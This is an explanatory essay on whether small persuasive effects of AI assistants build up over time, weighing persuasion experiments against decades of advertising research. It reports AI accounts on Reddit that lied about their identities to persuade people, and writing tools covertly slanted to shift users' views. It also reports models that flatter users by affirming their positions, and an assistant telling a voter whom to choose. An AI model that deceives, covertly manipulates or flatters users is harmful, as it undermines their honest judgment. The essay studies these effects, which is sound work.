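Fake accounts can persuade when they find people who want to argue. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Linch reports that the accounts' rate of changing minds put them in the 98th percentile of users. They also lied, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counselor. Nobody had recruited the readers or told them to pay attention, so this is one of the few cases in which AI persuaded people in the field. It fits the receive-then-accept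 argument, because people on the forum were already reading challenges to their opinions.

### Corrections and warnings

Even people a chatbot reaches may later hear the other side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when a chatbot had talked participants into a conspiracy theory, a corrective conversation reversed the new belief. This partly supports the premise that rival messages offset one another, but the researchers delivered the correction themselves. Outside an experiment, a correction is as hard to get to people as the original message, and people who have just come to believe a conspiracy theory may not look for one.

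Suspicion also weakens persuasion. In an American survey experiment, a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. If a warning reduced the effect by the same proportion in the British experiments, a 13-point shift would fall to about 9 points, leaving most of the effect in place.

Learning only that the persuader is a machine seems to reduce persuasion less. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, compared with a total effect of 0.36. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message when a virtual assistant is texting them. This evidence suggests that such a notice would do little to protect people who continue the conversation, although it might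 discourage some from starting one.

### The assistant people already use

All the failures so far involve a stranger trying to get a voter's attention, but a person who opens the same assistant every morning is already paying attention to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one Los Angeles voter, torn over the mayoral primary, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude how she could help stop Pratt. No campaign had paid to reach her, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

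If the 15% of voters who plan to consult a chatbot all used assistants that leaned the same way, and each voter shifted by 5 points, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.75 points. That is about 17 times the figure for the Meta advertisement and enough to decide a close race.

Defenders of the minimal-effects reading can reply that the Los Angeles voter already wanted to stop Pratt, so Claude was helping her act on a view she held. It may still have settled her choice between the other two candidates. The 0.75 points also depend on assistants pushing in one direction, and people who monitored chatbot answers across the California ballot told Higher Ground Labs that the leading models got the basics right. Kalla can also point to his eight-week experiment, in which covert argument shifted views only slightly.

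Chen and colleagues do, however, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships (one-sided feelings of friendship). They reply that long-term use would also cost a lot. That is true for a campaign that had to attract users and keep them for months, but a company whose assistant people already use every day has met that cost for other reasons. Tadepalli limits his argument to the direct communication of information and opinions, and sets aside an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate what it recommends.

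## The case that small influences build up over time

People who hold the cumulative reading start with an assistant that someone already uses every day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that some harms of AI come from widespread daily use, even when no single conversation looks wrong. Over many sessions, an assistant may keep agreeing with a user's account of a problem, learn which explanations the user accepts, and tailor its reassurance more closely to that user. A safety test that examines one reply at a time could easily miss this.

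"Small influences build up" can mean three different things, though, and evidence for one of them may tell us nothing about the others.

The most familiar kind of build-up happens within one person. Someone talks to an assistant hundreds of times a year, each conversation shifts their view slightly, and the shifts add up. This requires that part of each shift lasts until the next one, that the shifts are mostly in the same direction, and that later conversations still have something to add.

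Small shifts can also add up across many people, even if nobody changes much or for long. Suppose chatbots led one in a hundred users to switch sides in an election. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if they vote like everyone else, one candidate's support would rise by half a percentage point and the lead would change by about one point. That could decide a close race. The effect would have to be real, run in one direction, and bear on an outcome that small margins can decide. It would also be hard to detect. If opinion were evenly split and there were no earlier answers to compare, an experiment would need about 38,000 people for the 95% confidence interval around a one-point effect to exclude zero.

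The remaining claim is that AI could change what a society takes as normal. People judge which opinions are common or respectable partly from what they read and hear, as cultivation theory holds for television. If AI influences much of what people write, a view could come to seem ordinary even to those who never use a chatbot. For this to happen, AI must change what people say in public, and readers must treat the result as evidence of what others think. An experiment that gives a chatbot to some people and withholds it from others would miss much of this change, because both groups live in the same society.

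### Abelson's batting averages

The standard argument for taking small effects seriously uses an example from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked what percentage of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill among major-league players. Psychologists often judge a cause by this kind of percentage.

A player's batting average is the share of his official turns at bat that produce a hit. Abelson took 0.270 as the average for regular major-league players and 0.025 as the standard deviation between them. A single turn ends in either a hit (1) or no hit (0), which gives it a total variance of 0.270 × 0.730. The share that comes from skill is therefore:

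*0.025² ÷ (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.0032, or about a third of 1%*

Abelson put the question to faculty and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, who knew the statistic well. The median of their 61 guesses was 25%, about 75 times too high. Even if a manager could choose between a 0.320 hitter and a 0.220 hitter, skill would explain only 1.3% of the outcome of that one turn at bat.

Over a season, luck averages out, while differences in skill stay the same size. After 550 turns at bat, luck adds only 1/550 as much variance to a player's average as it does after one turn. With Abelson's numbers, skill then accounts for about 64% of the variation in players' averages. Abelson suggested that advertising might work in a similar way, so that one-off studies grossly understate its long-run influence. For this to hold, he said, researchers must be confident that the small effect is above zero,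 and the process must leave substantial room for effects to accumulate.

The baseball analogy only partly carries over to persuasion. A hit in April still counts in September, but there is no similar running total of the influences on a person's opinion. Experiments on AI persuasion also already average over thousands of people, which removes most of the luck. Abelson's result is a good reason not to dismiss an influence because it explains little of one person's answer on one day, but it gives no reason to expect a 2-point average effect to grow into a 20-point one.

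The argument that small influences build up applies better to actions than to opinions. A donation or vote still counts after the opinion behind it has faded. By the follow-up to the British charity experiment, the effect on giving was no longer detectable, but people had already donated the money.

### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, turned Abelson's example into general advice. They measure effects by the correlation *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Abelson's figure for a single turn at bat is an *r* of about 0.056. Funder and Ozer call an *r* of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential before very long. An *r* of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 SD between two groups of equal size, roughly three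 times the shift that Kalla's covert chatbot produced.

One of their examples is an agreeable student who arrives at college and has 20 social encounters a day. Even if the effect of agreeableness on how well each encounter goes is only *r* = 0.05, in less than a month she will have had as many encounters as a baseball player has at-bats in a season, and she should be noticeably more popular as a result.

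Another of their examples illustrates how an effect's consequences can accumulate even if the effect itself stays the same size or fades each time. Someone with an unpleasant job comes home tired each evening and is slightly more likely to snap at their spouse. They recover overnight, so the tiredness never builds up. After two years of slightly more frequent quarrels, the marriage may still be worse.

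Funder and Ozer accept that repetition can also weaken an effect, because people stop responding to a stimulus they have met many times. They warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to come entirely from a flaw in the study, and that a study needs about 1,500 people to distinguish an *r* of 0.05 from zero.

Many psychologists took up the encouraging half of this advice. In *Not all effects are indispensable* (2023), Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 papers that cited another prominent defense of small effects. Thirty-one of them cited it to argue that a result was important, and none of the 48 considered an argument against a result's importance. Anvari and colleagues worry that psychologists, who used to dismiss small effects by reflex, have begun to accept them just as automatically.

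Anvari and colleagues don't deny that effects can accumulate, but they object that researchers name one process that would enlarge an effect and ignore others that would shrink it. People get used to a repeated message, or notice the pressure and push back, or drift back to where they started. In a classic street experiment, passers-by were more likely to look up at an empty sky if others were already doing so, but having more than five people looking up made little further difference. Effects can also spread. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, voting messages also affected the voting of recipients' close friends. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will accumulate to say which of these processes will dominate, and why, in a form that others can test.

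Simple arithmetic supports the cumulative reading. In Britain, a conversation with an AI still had an effect of 1.9 points five to ten months later. If weekly conversations each added that much, they would shift opinion by 99 points on a 100-point scale in a year. Nobody expects that, so saturation or resistance must set in at some point, and the disagreement is about how soon.

Writing about AI often assumes that small influences build up without showing that they do. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* measures associations in language, some of them modest, and then states that a small bias spread through billions of daily interactions can meaningfully influence how people see one another. That may be true, but measuring a bias in text doesn't show how much of it readers absorb, or whether the effect grows with repeated exposure.

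Some laboratory evidence shows that repeated contact with a biased AI can change people's judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Working alone for 150 trials, they started with a slight bias and lost it. The researchers then showed them a biased AI's answer on each of 300 further trials. Participants switched their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their judgments became more biased. The influence built up within individuals, but over hundreds of quick perceptual decisions in which people have no prior conviction to defend, so political opinions may not change in the same way.

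### What daily use of an assistant changes

Most older examples of accumulation concern messages that reach people occasionally, but AI assistants have quickly become part of many people's routine. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in May that 65% had used a language model in the past week.

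Estimates of daily AI use vary with the survey question. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported daily use.

Little of this use is about elections. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of American adults were doing so, a smaller share than the 15% of voters who had said in an earlier poll that they planned to. If assistants are shifting political views on a large scale, most of the influence must come through other tasks, such as drafting an email or summarizing an article. People don't expect persuasion during these tasks, so they have less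 reason to be on guard.

A popular assistant can also bring the same slant to everyone who raises a subject, across millions of conversations. A biased canvasser affects only the people on one street, and another canvasser may lean the other way. Small effects adding up across many people are therefore a more serious possibility for AI than for most human persuaders.

Memory could add to an assistant's influence by letting it choose arguments that fit what a user cares about. The evidence for this is modest so far, with tailoring adding less than half a point in the large British experiments. However, the models in those experiments had only a few facts about each stranger, while an assistant may have months of a user's conversations to draw on.

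People also tend to feel that they are in charge. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes interviews and observation of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They often felt that continued use had given them more control over their lives, which helped keep them using it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers, but only 22% said they had ever felt manipulated. The 22% figure is less reassuring because people can't reliably tell when an AI has influenced them.

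### Biased writing assistants

Experiments with writing tools suggest that they often can't. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others used a tool that suggested continuations whenever they paused, like predictive text in email. The researchers had secretly instructed the tool's model, a version of GPT-3, to favor one side.

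People whose tool favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it in their posts. This might be partly because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing, as the effect on the posts was larger among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and their stated opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. In a task that took about six minutes, the two versions of the tool each shifted opinion by about 0.2 SD, more than half the effect of Kalla's openly persuasive conversation.

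Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Even when the tool contradicted their own view, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two experiments on more contentious subjects, published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Suggestions in favor of testing moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group read the same AI arguments as a list before writing unaided. Their views moved less, so writing with the tool seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

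The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Because they selected themselves into this group, they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result makes it unlikely that the effect comes only from people lazily accepting suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants again moved towards the tool's position. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference. By contrast, a warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% in the American experiment on openly political conversations. Warnings may work better when people expect an argument, but the two studies differ in too many ways to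 be sure.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another mechanism. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so a person could reject every bad argument and still write a one-sided essay.

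These experiments matter for the cumulative reading because ordinary writing offers many occasions for such influence. But they measured only a single session, using tools that the researchers had made strongly one-sided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position. That follows if a commercial model leans consistently one way on an issue, though the effect on each user would probably be smaller than in the experiments because the slant would be milder.

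Writing tools are also the most likely way for AI to change what a society considers normal, because other people read what is written with them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats AI help as a source of systematic differences in how readers perceive writers and their opinions. If readers misjudge what one writer thinks, they could also misjudge what most people think when many writers use the same tool. Showing that this shifts public norms would require evidence about whole communities over years.

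### Arguing back

People may also resist open disagreement less when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. Tomaino had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite side. The partner was always a language model, but some participants believed it was another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

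Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little chance of changing a machine's, because they assume its position is fixed. Arguing also protects people's existing beliefs, because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason to hold them. When they don't bother to argue, they lose that protection.

Three further tests support this account. Tomaino found that the AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that it could be persuaded and when they had the explicit goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message. If it came simply from people trusting machines more, it should have survived in that last case.

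It is uncertain how far this extends to politics. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive about tuition whether it presented itself as a human or as an AI. People may defend a political position no matter who challenges it, but give up a preference about exercise more easily. Not everyone stays polite with a machine, either. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes conspiracy believers who dismissed a chatbot as gullible, with those most invested in a theory resisting most.

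Tomaino's finding may therefore apply best to the small practical questions that make up much of everyday AI use. The cumulative reading would be stronger if people stayed equally passive after months with the same assistant, but they might instead learn that it changes its answers when challenged and start arguing more.

### Opposing influences and effects that fade

If influence accumulates, opposing influence should accumulate as well. Someone who uses a slanted assistant also has friends, reads the news, and may use a second assistant with a different slant. Supporters of the cumulative reading can reply that these influences cancel out only if someone pushes back about as hard. Rival campaigns do so because they can see each other's advertisements, but a bias that users don't notice in a writing tool may attract no opposition.

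This reply assumes that assistants push their users in a common direction, but they often seem to follow the user instead. The Transmitter describes a test in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either debated controversial topics with a chatbot that had its own position or read a fixed statement. The participants' opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant made both shifts larger.

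The effects of constant agreement could still build up without changing average opinion. If half a population moved 3 points to the left and the other half 3 points to the right, the average would stay the same, but the gap between them would grow by 6 points. People in the research described by The Transmitter trusted the agreeable models more and were more likely to return to them, so their exposure might grow too. This cumulative influence would differ from a single model's slant spreading through a whole population.

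A simpler objection is that effects fade, and an effect that has vanished leaves nothing for the next one to add to. This is a strong objection when someone hears an argument once a year, but a daily user may meet the same slant again before the last shift has worn off. In the earlier British experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after a month. Another conversation within that month might add to what remained, or at least restore what had faded.

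A temporary influence can have a lasting effect if someone makes a decision while it lasts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, though its design couldn't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time people spent thinking. People often consult an assistant while they are making up their minds, and the values active at that moment are especially likely to guide the choice. For example, someone who accepts a job offer soon after discussing it with an assistant will still have the job after their priorities have returned to normal.

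## Whether repeated messages add up: a model and the evidence from advertising

Each conversation with a slanted assistant may push a daily user's view a little, and between conversations the view drifts back. Where the view settles depends on the size of each push and how fast it drifts back. Companies that advertise every week also need to know whether repeated messages add up. Marketing researchers have studied this since the 1960s, and they have a simple model and decades of experiments to check it against.

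### The stock model

In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow described advertising as an investment that builds a stock of "goodwill" towards a product. The stock shrinks over time, so a company has to keep advertising to maintain it. Simon Broadbent, of the advertising agency Leo Burnett in London, adapted the idea for analysts trying to explain sales figures. PPC Land, a marketing news site, credits him with coining the name "adstock" in 1979.

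Fry, Broadbent and Dixon (1999), in *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias*, set out the calculation. Let *r* be the share of the effect that survives from one day to the next, and *b* the effect of one new exposure. Then:

*today's effect = r × yesterday's effect + b*

Suppose 90% survives each day and every exposure adds 1 point. The effect is 1 point on the first day, 1.9 on the second and 2.71 on the third. It grows more slowly each day, because a larger effect has more to lose overnight. As it approaches 10 points, the overnight loss approaches a full point, which is all that the next exposure restores. An unbroken run of daily exposures therefore levels off where the loss equals the gain:

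*ceiling = b ÷ (1 − r)*

If the exposures stop, the effect halves every ln 0.5 ÷ ln *r* days. This half-life is about 6.6 days in the example.

The ceiling is very sensitive to retention. If 99% of the effect remained after each day instead of 90%, the ceiling would be 100 points instead of 10, even though each exposure would be no stronger.

### Putting in figures from AI experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. If the effect loses the same share every day, the midpoint of 39% after 30 days gives a daily retention of about 0.969, because 0.969 to the 30th power is about 0.39. The half-life is then about 22 days, and the ceiling is about 32 times *b*.

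Suppose a slanted assistant moves a daily user's view by 0.1 point a day on a 0 to 100 scale. This figure is an illustration that nobody has measured, and it is less than a hundredth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the 2026 British experiments. With these numbers, the user's view would settle about 3.2 points from where it started.

This result gives both readings some support. The effect of a push far too small for any ordinary experiment to detect has grown 32-fold, which fits the cumulative reading, on which small effects can build up. But the growth soon slows. The effect reaches 83% of its ceiling in eight weeks, and another ten years of daily use would add at most the remaining 17%. If the user stopped using the assistant, half the effect would be gone in about three weeks.

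The ceiling depends heavily on how much of the effect lasts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks, which implies a half-life of 43 days and a ceiling of 6.3 points, about twice the previous estimate.

The half-life of 22 days is close to what many advertisers assume. *Advertising Empirical Generalizations* (2009) includes the rule that advertising typically has a half-life of three to four weeks. Fry and colleagues cite research that puts it at 7 to 12 weeks for short-term effects on sales, but warn that advertising's effects appear to last longer when the data points are further apart. According to *A Micromodeling Approach to Investigate the Advertising-Sales Relationship*, the carryover also varies with how much a company has already spent. A half-life for AI estimated from a single follow-up after a month should be treated with at least as much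 caution.

When each exposure has a strong effect, the totals are too high to be believable even with fading. If weekly conversations each had an effect of 12.9 points, with the same retention, the total would level off at about 65 points, so the model must also include saturation.

### Fast-fading and slow-fading effects

If the effect of the chats in the 2026 experiments had the same half-life of 22 days, less than 1% of it would have been left after five months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14% was left after five to ten months, and even the low end of the range for that estimate is about 3%.

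The obvious fix is to split each effect into two parts, one that fades within weeks and one that lasts much longer. A person might forget most of the 37 claims in a conversation by the end of the month but remember one striking figure for years, or keep a general impression after forgetting all the reasons for it. The advertising analysts Broadbent and Fry make the same split in *Adstock Modelling for the Long Term*. They use adstock with a short half-life for effects that last a few weeks, and suggest that half-lives above 13 weeks probably reflect something slower.

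Several combinations of fast and slow decay fit a retention of 39% after one month and 14% after ten. The table compares two of them with the single half-life. It shows the total effect, in points, of a daily push of 0.1 point, assuming no opposing push and no saturation.

| How each day's push fades | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it has a half-life of 22 days | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
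| A quarter has a half-life of a year, the rest about 13 days | 2.7 | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| 14% never fades, the rest has a half-life of about 17 days | 2.7 | 7.2 | 27.7 |

The three totals match to the first decimal place after eight weeks, but after five years they range from 3 points to nearly 28. An eight-week trial with no later follow-up could therefore measure the total perfectly and still not show how large it would be years later.

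The five-year figures are not forecasts. The last one depends on the 14%, and using the two ends of that estimate's range gives results from about 9 to about 48 points. It also assumes that every conversation adds its own permanent effect. A second conversation might instead remind the user of the same striking number, which would renew the slow part without making it bigger. No experiment on AI persuasion has tested which of these happens, and the cumulative reading depends heavily on the answer.

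### When further exposures add less

In the stock model, the hundredth exposure has as much effect as the first. In two large bodies of psychological research on simple repetition, however, the first few exposures produce most of the effect.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a statement more because one has met it before. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Average ratings for repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for new ones did not rise. In 2021 Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated some statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but in smaller and smaller steps, along a roughly logarithmic curve.

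On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of exposures adds the same amount, so going from 1 exposure to 2 adds as much as going from 16 to 32. If a daily user's opinion followed such a curve and the effects didn't fade, the rise over ten years would be only about 2.4 times the rise over the first month. The effects would still accumulate, but far less than if each day added the same amount.

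The other body of research concerns mere exposure. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people rate unfamiliar things, such as nonsense words and photographs of strangers, more favorably the more often they have seen them. A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure but eventually falls, apparently because people get bored.

People have little reason to argue with trivia statements or nonsense words, so neither effect is certain to carry over to politics. A 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty is more relevant because it used a persuasive message, which students heard one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but fell after five, and the students who heard the message most often also thought of more objections. An assistant that kept making the same case for rail nationalization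 could lose support in the same way, although it would have little need to repeat its wording.

Advertisements wear out on a similar schedule. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, found that in experiments people's attitudes were most favorable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and had not leveled off by the eighth exposure. Memory of an advertisement can keep improving after attitudes stop improving, so a researcher who measured only memory would overestimate how long repetition keeps persuading. At one exposure a day, a person would reach ten exposures in less than two weeks.

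How much saturation lowers the ceiling depends on what causes it. Suppose the arguments for a policy could never move someone by more than *M* points, and each exposure works less well the closer they get to that limit. The new effect each day is then *b* × (1 − yesterday's effect ÷ *M*), and the ceiling becomes:

*ceiling = b ÷ (1 − r + b ÷ M)*

If *M* is 20 points and daily retention is 0.969, as before, a strong push of 1 point a day would level off at 12 points instead of 32. The weak push of 0.1 point a day would level off at 2.8 instead of 3.2. Saturation of this kind therefore has little effect on the weak daily influence that worries supporters of the cumulative reading.

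Wear-out after a fixed number of exposures limits weak messages much more than strong ones, because weak messages need more exposures to add up to a large effect. If the assistant's slant stopped working after ten encounters, a push of 0.1 point a day would peak at less than 1 point and then fade. The total effect therefore depends on whether people tire of the slant. They can only tire of something they notice, and users of the biased writing tools mostly didn't notice the bias.

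Opposing messages are simpler to add to the model. If friends, newspapers or another assistant push back by *c* points a day, the ceiling becomes (*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *r*), which is zero when *c* equals *b*. The retention figures already include some of this opposition, because participants read the news and talked to people as usual during the month between surveys. Subtracting an average amount of opposition would count that part twice.

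### A year of heavier television advertising

The closest thing to a long experiment on whether repeated messages add up comes from television advertising. In the 1980s, researchers ran split-cable tests, using a system called BehaviorScan to send different commercials to different households on the same cable network and record what each household bought.

Lodish and colleagues (1995), in *How TV-Advertising Works*, analyzed 389 TV advertising experiments. Spending more relative to competitors did not generally raise sales. Changing the message or the media plan was more likely to raise them, at least for products that people buy often and that shops seldom promote. This suggests that the number of conversations with an AI assistant may matter less than whether the assistant says anything new.

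The same tests give a reason to be careful with survey results, because the standard recall and persuasion measures that advertisers use to try out a commercial were not strongly related to the sales it later produced.

*A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect* followed some of the households for longer. In 55 tests of established products, one group saw heavier advertising than a matched group for a year. The extra advertising then stopped, and the researchers tracked both groups for another two years. In tests where the extra advertising had raised sales significantly in the first year, further gains over the next two years roughly doubled the total.

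That is much more than an adstock model with a short half-life would predict. With a half-life of four weeks, the advertising effect remaining at the end of the year would add only about 11% to the first year's gain. For the two later years together to match the first, the half-life would have to be about half a year.

Most of the later gain came from households in the test group buying the product at a higher rate. One explanation is that the advertising started a habit that lasted. Someone who switches coffee because of a commercial may keep buying the new brand because they like it or are used to it, long after they have forgotten the commercial.

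The tests that "worked" were also selected for showing a significant gain in the first year. A test was more likely to show one if the households shown more advertising happened to be growing fonder of the product anyway, and that difference would probably persist. This could explain some of the doubling, but hardly all of it unless the households were badly matched.

Marketers turned the result into a rule of thumb. WARC, a marketing research service, reported a later study by CBS, Kellogg's and Nielsen Catalina Solutions suggesting that many brands underestimate the long-term effect of advertising. CBS sells television advertising, so it has a fairly clear interest in that conclusion.

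The 55 tests also offer some support for the minimal-effects reading. When a year of extra advertising had no significant effect on sales, there was, on average, no effect in the next two years either. If small, undetected effects had been accumulating in those households, some should have shown up by then. This makes it harder to dismiss a long trial that finds no effect by saying that the influence is real but still building.

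These tests don't rule out a cumulative effect. The extra advertising ended after twelve months, so they can't show what a second and third year of it would have done. They were also fairly small. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, note that the BehaviorScan markets had about 3,000 households in total, and they think the tests probably had little chance of detecting small effects.

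### Spacing

In the stock model, advertising always works best just before a decision, because the effect has less time to fade. With the AI retention figures, two equally strong exposures, the second on the day of the decision, add up to 1.97 times *b* if the first came a day earlier and 1.39 times *b* if it came 30 days earlier.

Sahni (2013), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, ran online field experiments that varied when people saw advertisements. People were more likely to buy when the advertisements were further apart, even if that meant moving some of them away from the moment of purchase. The results contradict the Nerlove–Arrow model and support one based on how memory works.

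The result fits many laboratory experiments in which people learned better from repetitions spread over time than from the same number bunched together. Sawyer, Janiszewski and Noel describe this pattern as undisputed in *The Spacing Effects of Multiple Exposures on Memory*. A student who revises for an hour on each of five evenings usually remembers more than one who revises for five hours on Sunday.

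The evidence on spacing favors the cumulative reading. Someone who uses an assistant for a few minutes a day sees its messages on about the best schedule for remembering them. An experimenter who packs ten conversations into one afternoon would probably underestimate the effect of the same ten spread over ten weeks. But Sahni measured purchases and the laboratory experiments measured learning, and people can remember an argument without being convinced by it.

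### What ordinary advertising achieves

Most people in rich countries have seen ads for certain brands thousands of times. If the effects of repetition added up without limit, those brands should be selling far more because of the ads. Shapiro and colleagues looked for an effect of advertising on sales for 288 large American brands of packaged goods, using scanner data from shops.

They used a version of the stock model in which 90% of the advertising effect survives from one week to the next, so their estimates already include a year's worth of build-up. The estimates are elasticities, the percentage change in sales that follows from a 1% change in advertising. The median was 0.014, which means that a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more.

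| Result for the 288 brands | Share of brands |
|---|---|
| Positive effect, statistically distinguishable from zero | 26% |
| Not distinguishable from zero | 66% |
| Negative effect, distinguishable from zero | 7% |

Small samples don't explain the weak results. When the researchers kept only the brands where they had a reasonable chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05, the median elasticity fell to 0.0085. The typical effect was still small when they let carryover vary by brand instead of fixing it at 90%.

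Sales data can overstate the effect of advertising because companies advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. Shapiro and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the same shops over time, adjusting for season and national trends, and relying on chance variation in how companies buy airtime. For example, a cheap slot might come up in Denver one week and in Phoenix the next. Without these corrections, the median elasticity was 0.030, about twice the corrected figure. Any comparison between people who choose to use an assistant heavily and people who don't will have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

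Most of this advertising doesn't pay for itself. Assuming a profit margin of 30%, Shapiro and colleagues estimated that only 12% of brands made money on a typical week's advertising. For the median brand with a positive effect, advertising would have to be more than five times as effective for that week's spending to break even. About a third of brands did better with their whole schedule of advertising than they would have with none.

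These numbers favor the minimal-effects reading, but almost everyone already knows the brands in this sample. The study therefore measures what more advertising adds after years of it, at the flat end of the curve, and can't show how much the first few years added. Someone who has used an assistant for three months may be on a much steeper part of the curve.

Researchers also disagree about whether television advertising has become weaker. The median of 0.014 and mean of 0.023 are lower than the average of 0.05 in the older split-cable tests. Shapiro and colleagues consider this consistent with a decline over three decades. But Hu, Hayati and colleagues, in *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, describe split-cable results up to 2003 in which heavier advertising of established products worked better after the mid-1990s than before.

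### Effects too small to see

Advertising is much older than chatbots and has far more money behind it, but nobody has settled how well it works. Lewis and Rao (2015) explain why in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. They analyzed 25 online field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, which is too wide for a company to tell a large loss from a large profit.

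Spending varies so much from person to person that an advertisement's effect is hard to measure. Lewis and Rao often found a standard deviation ten times the average. If customers spent an average of $10 during a campaign, the standard deviation would be $100, but the advertisement might need to raise the average by only a few cents to pay for itself. An informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data (a person-week is one person followed for one week).

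According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect on customers. Only 3 were large enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that earned a 50% return.

A failure to find an effect on sales is therefore often weak evidence that there isn't one. This helps supporters of the cumulative reading defend it against null results, but it isn't evidence for that reading. The retailers in these experiments couldn't tell whether an influence they were unable to measure was worth a great deal of money or nothing.

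Opinion surveys are much less noisy than shopping data. On a 0 to 100 scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, the standard deviation is half the average, rather than ten times the average as it is for shopping. Researchers studying AI and opinion can therefore detect proportionally far smaller changes with the same number of people. If they study behavior instead, such as which products people buy after months with an assistant, they will have the same difficulty detecting small effects that Lewis and Rao had.

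### Brand preferences that last for decades

The most striking evidence of long-run build-up comes from people who moved to a different part of the country. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2010) combined shopping records with data on where people had lived. The market shares of well-known brands differ widely across the United States, so someone who grew up where one coffee brand dominates may later live where another does.

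The researchers separated past experience from present circumstances by comparing people who had moved from another state with their new neighbors. Two neighbors who use the same supermarket face the same prices, shelves and current advertising. If the newcomer still buys more of the brand that dominates in their old state, the difference must come from something in their past.

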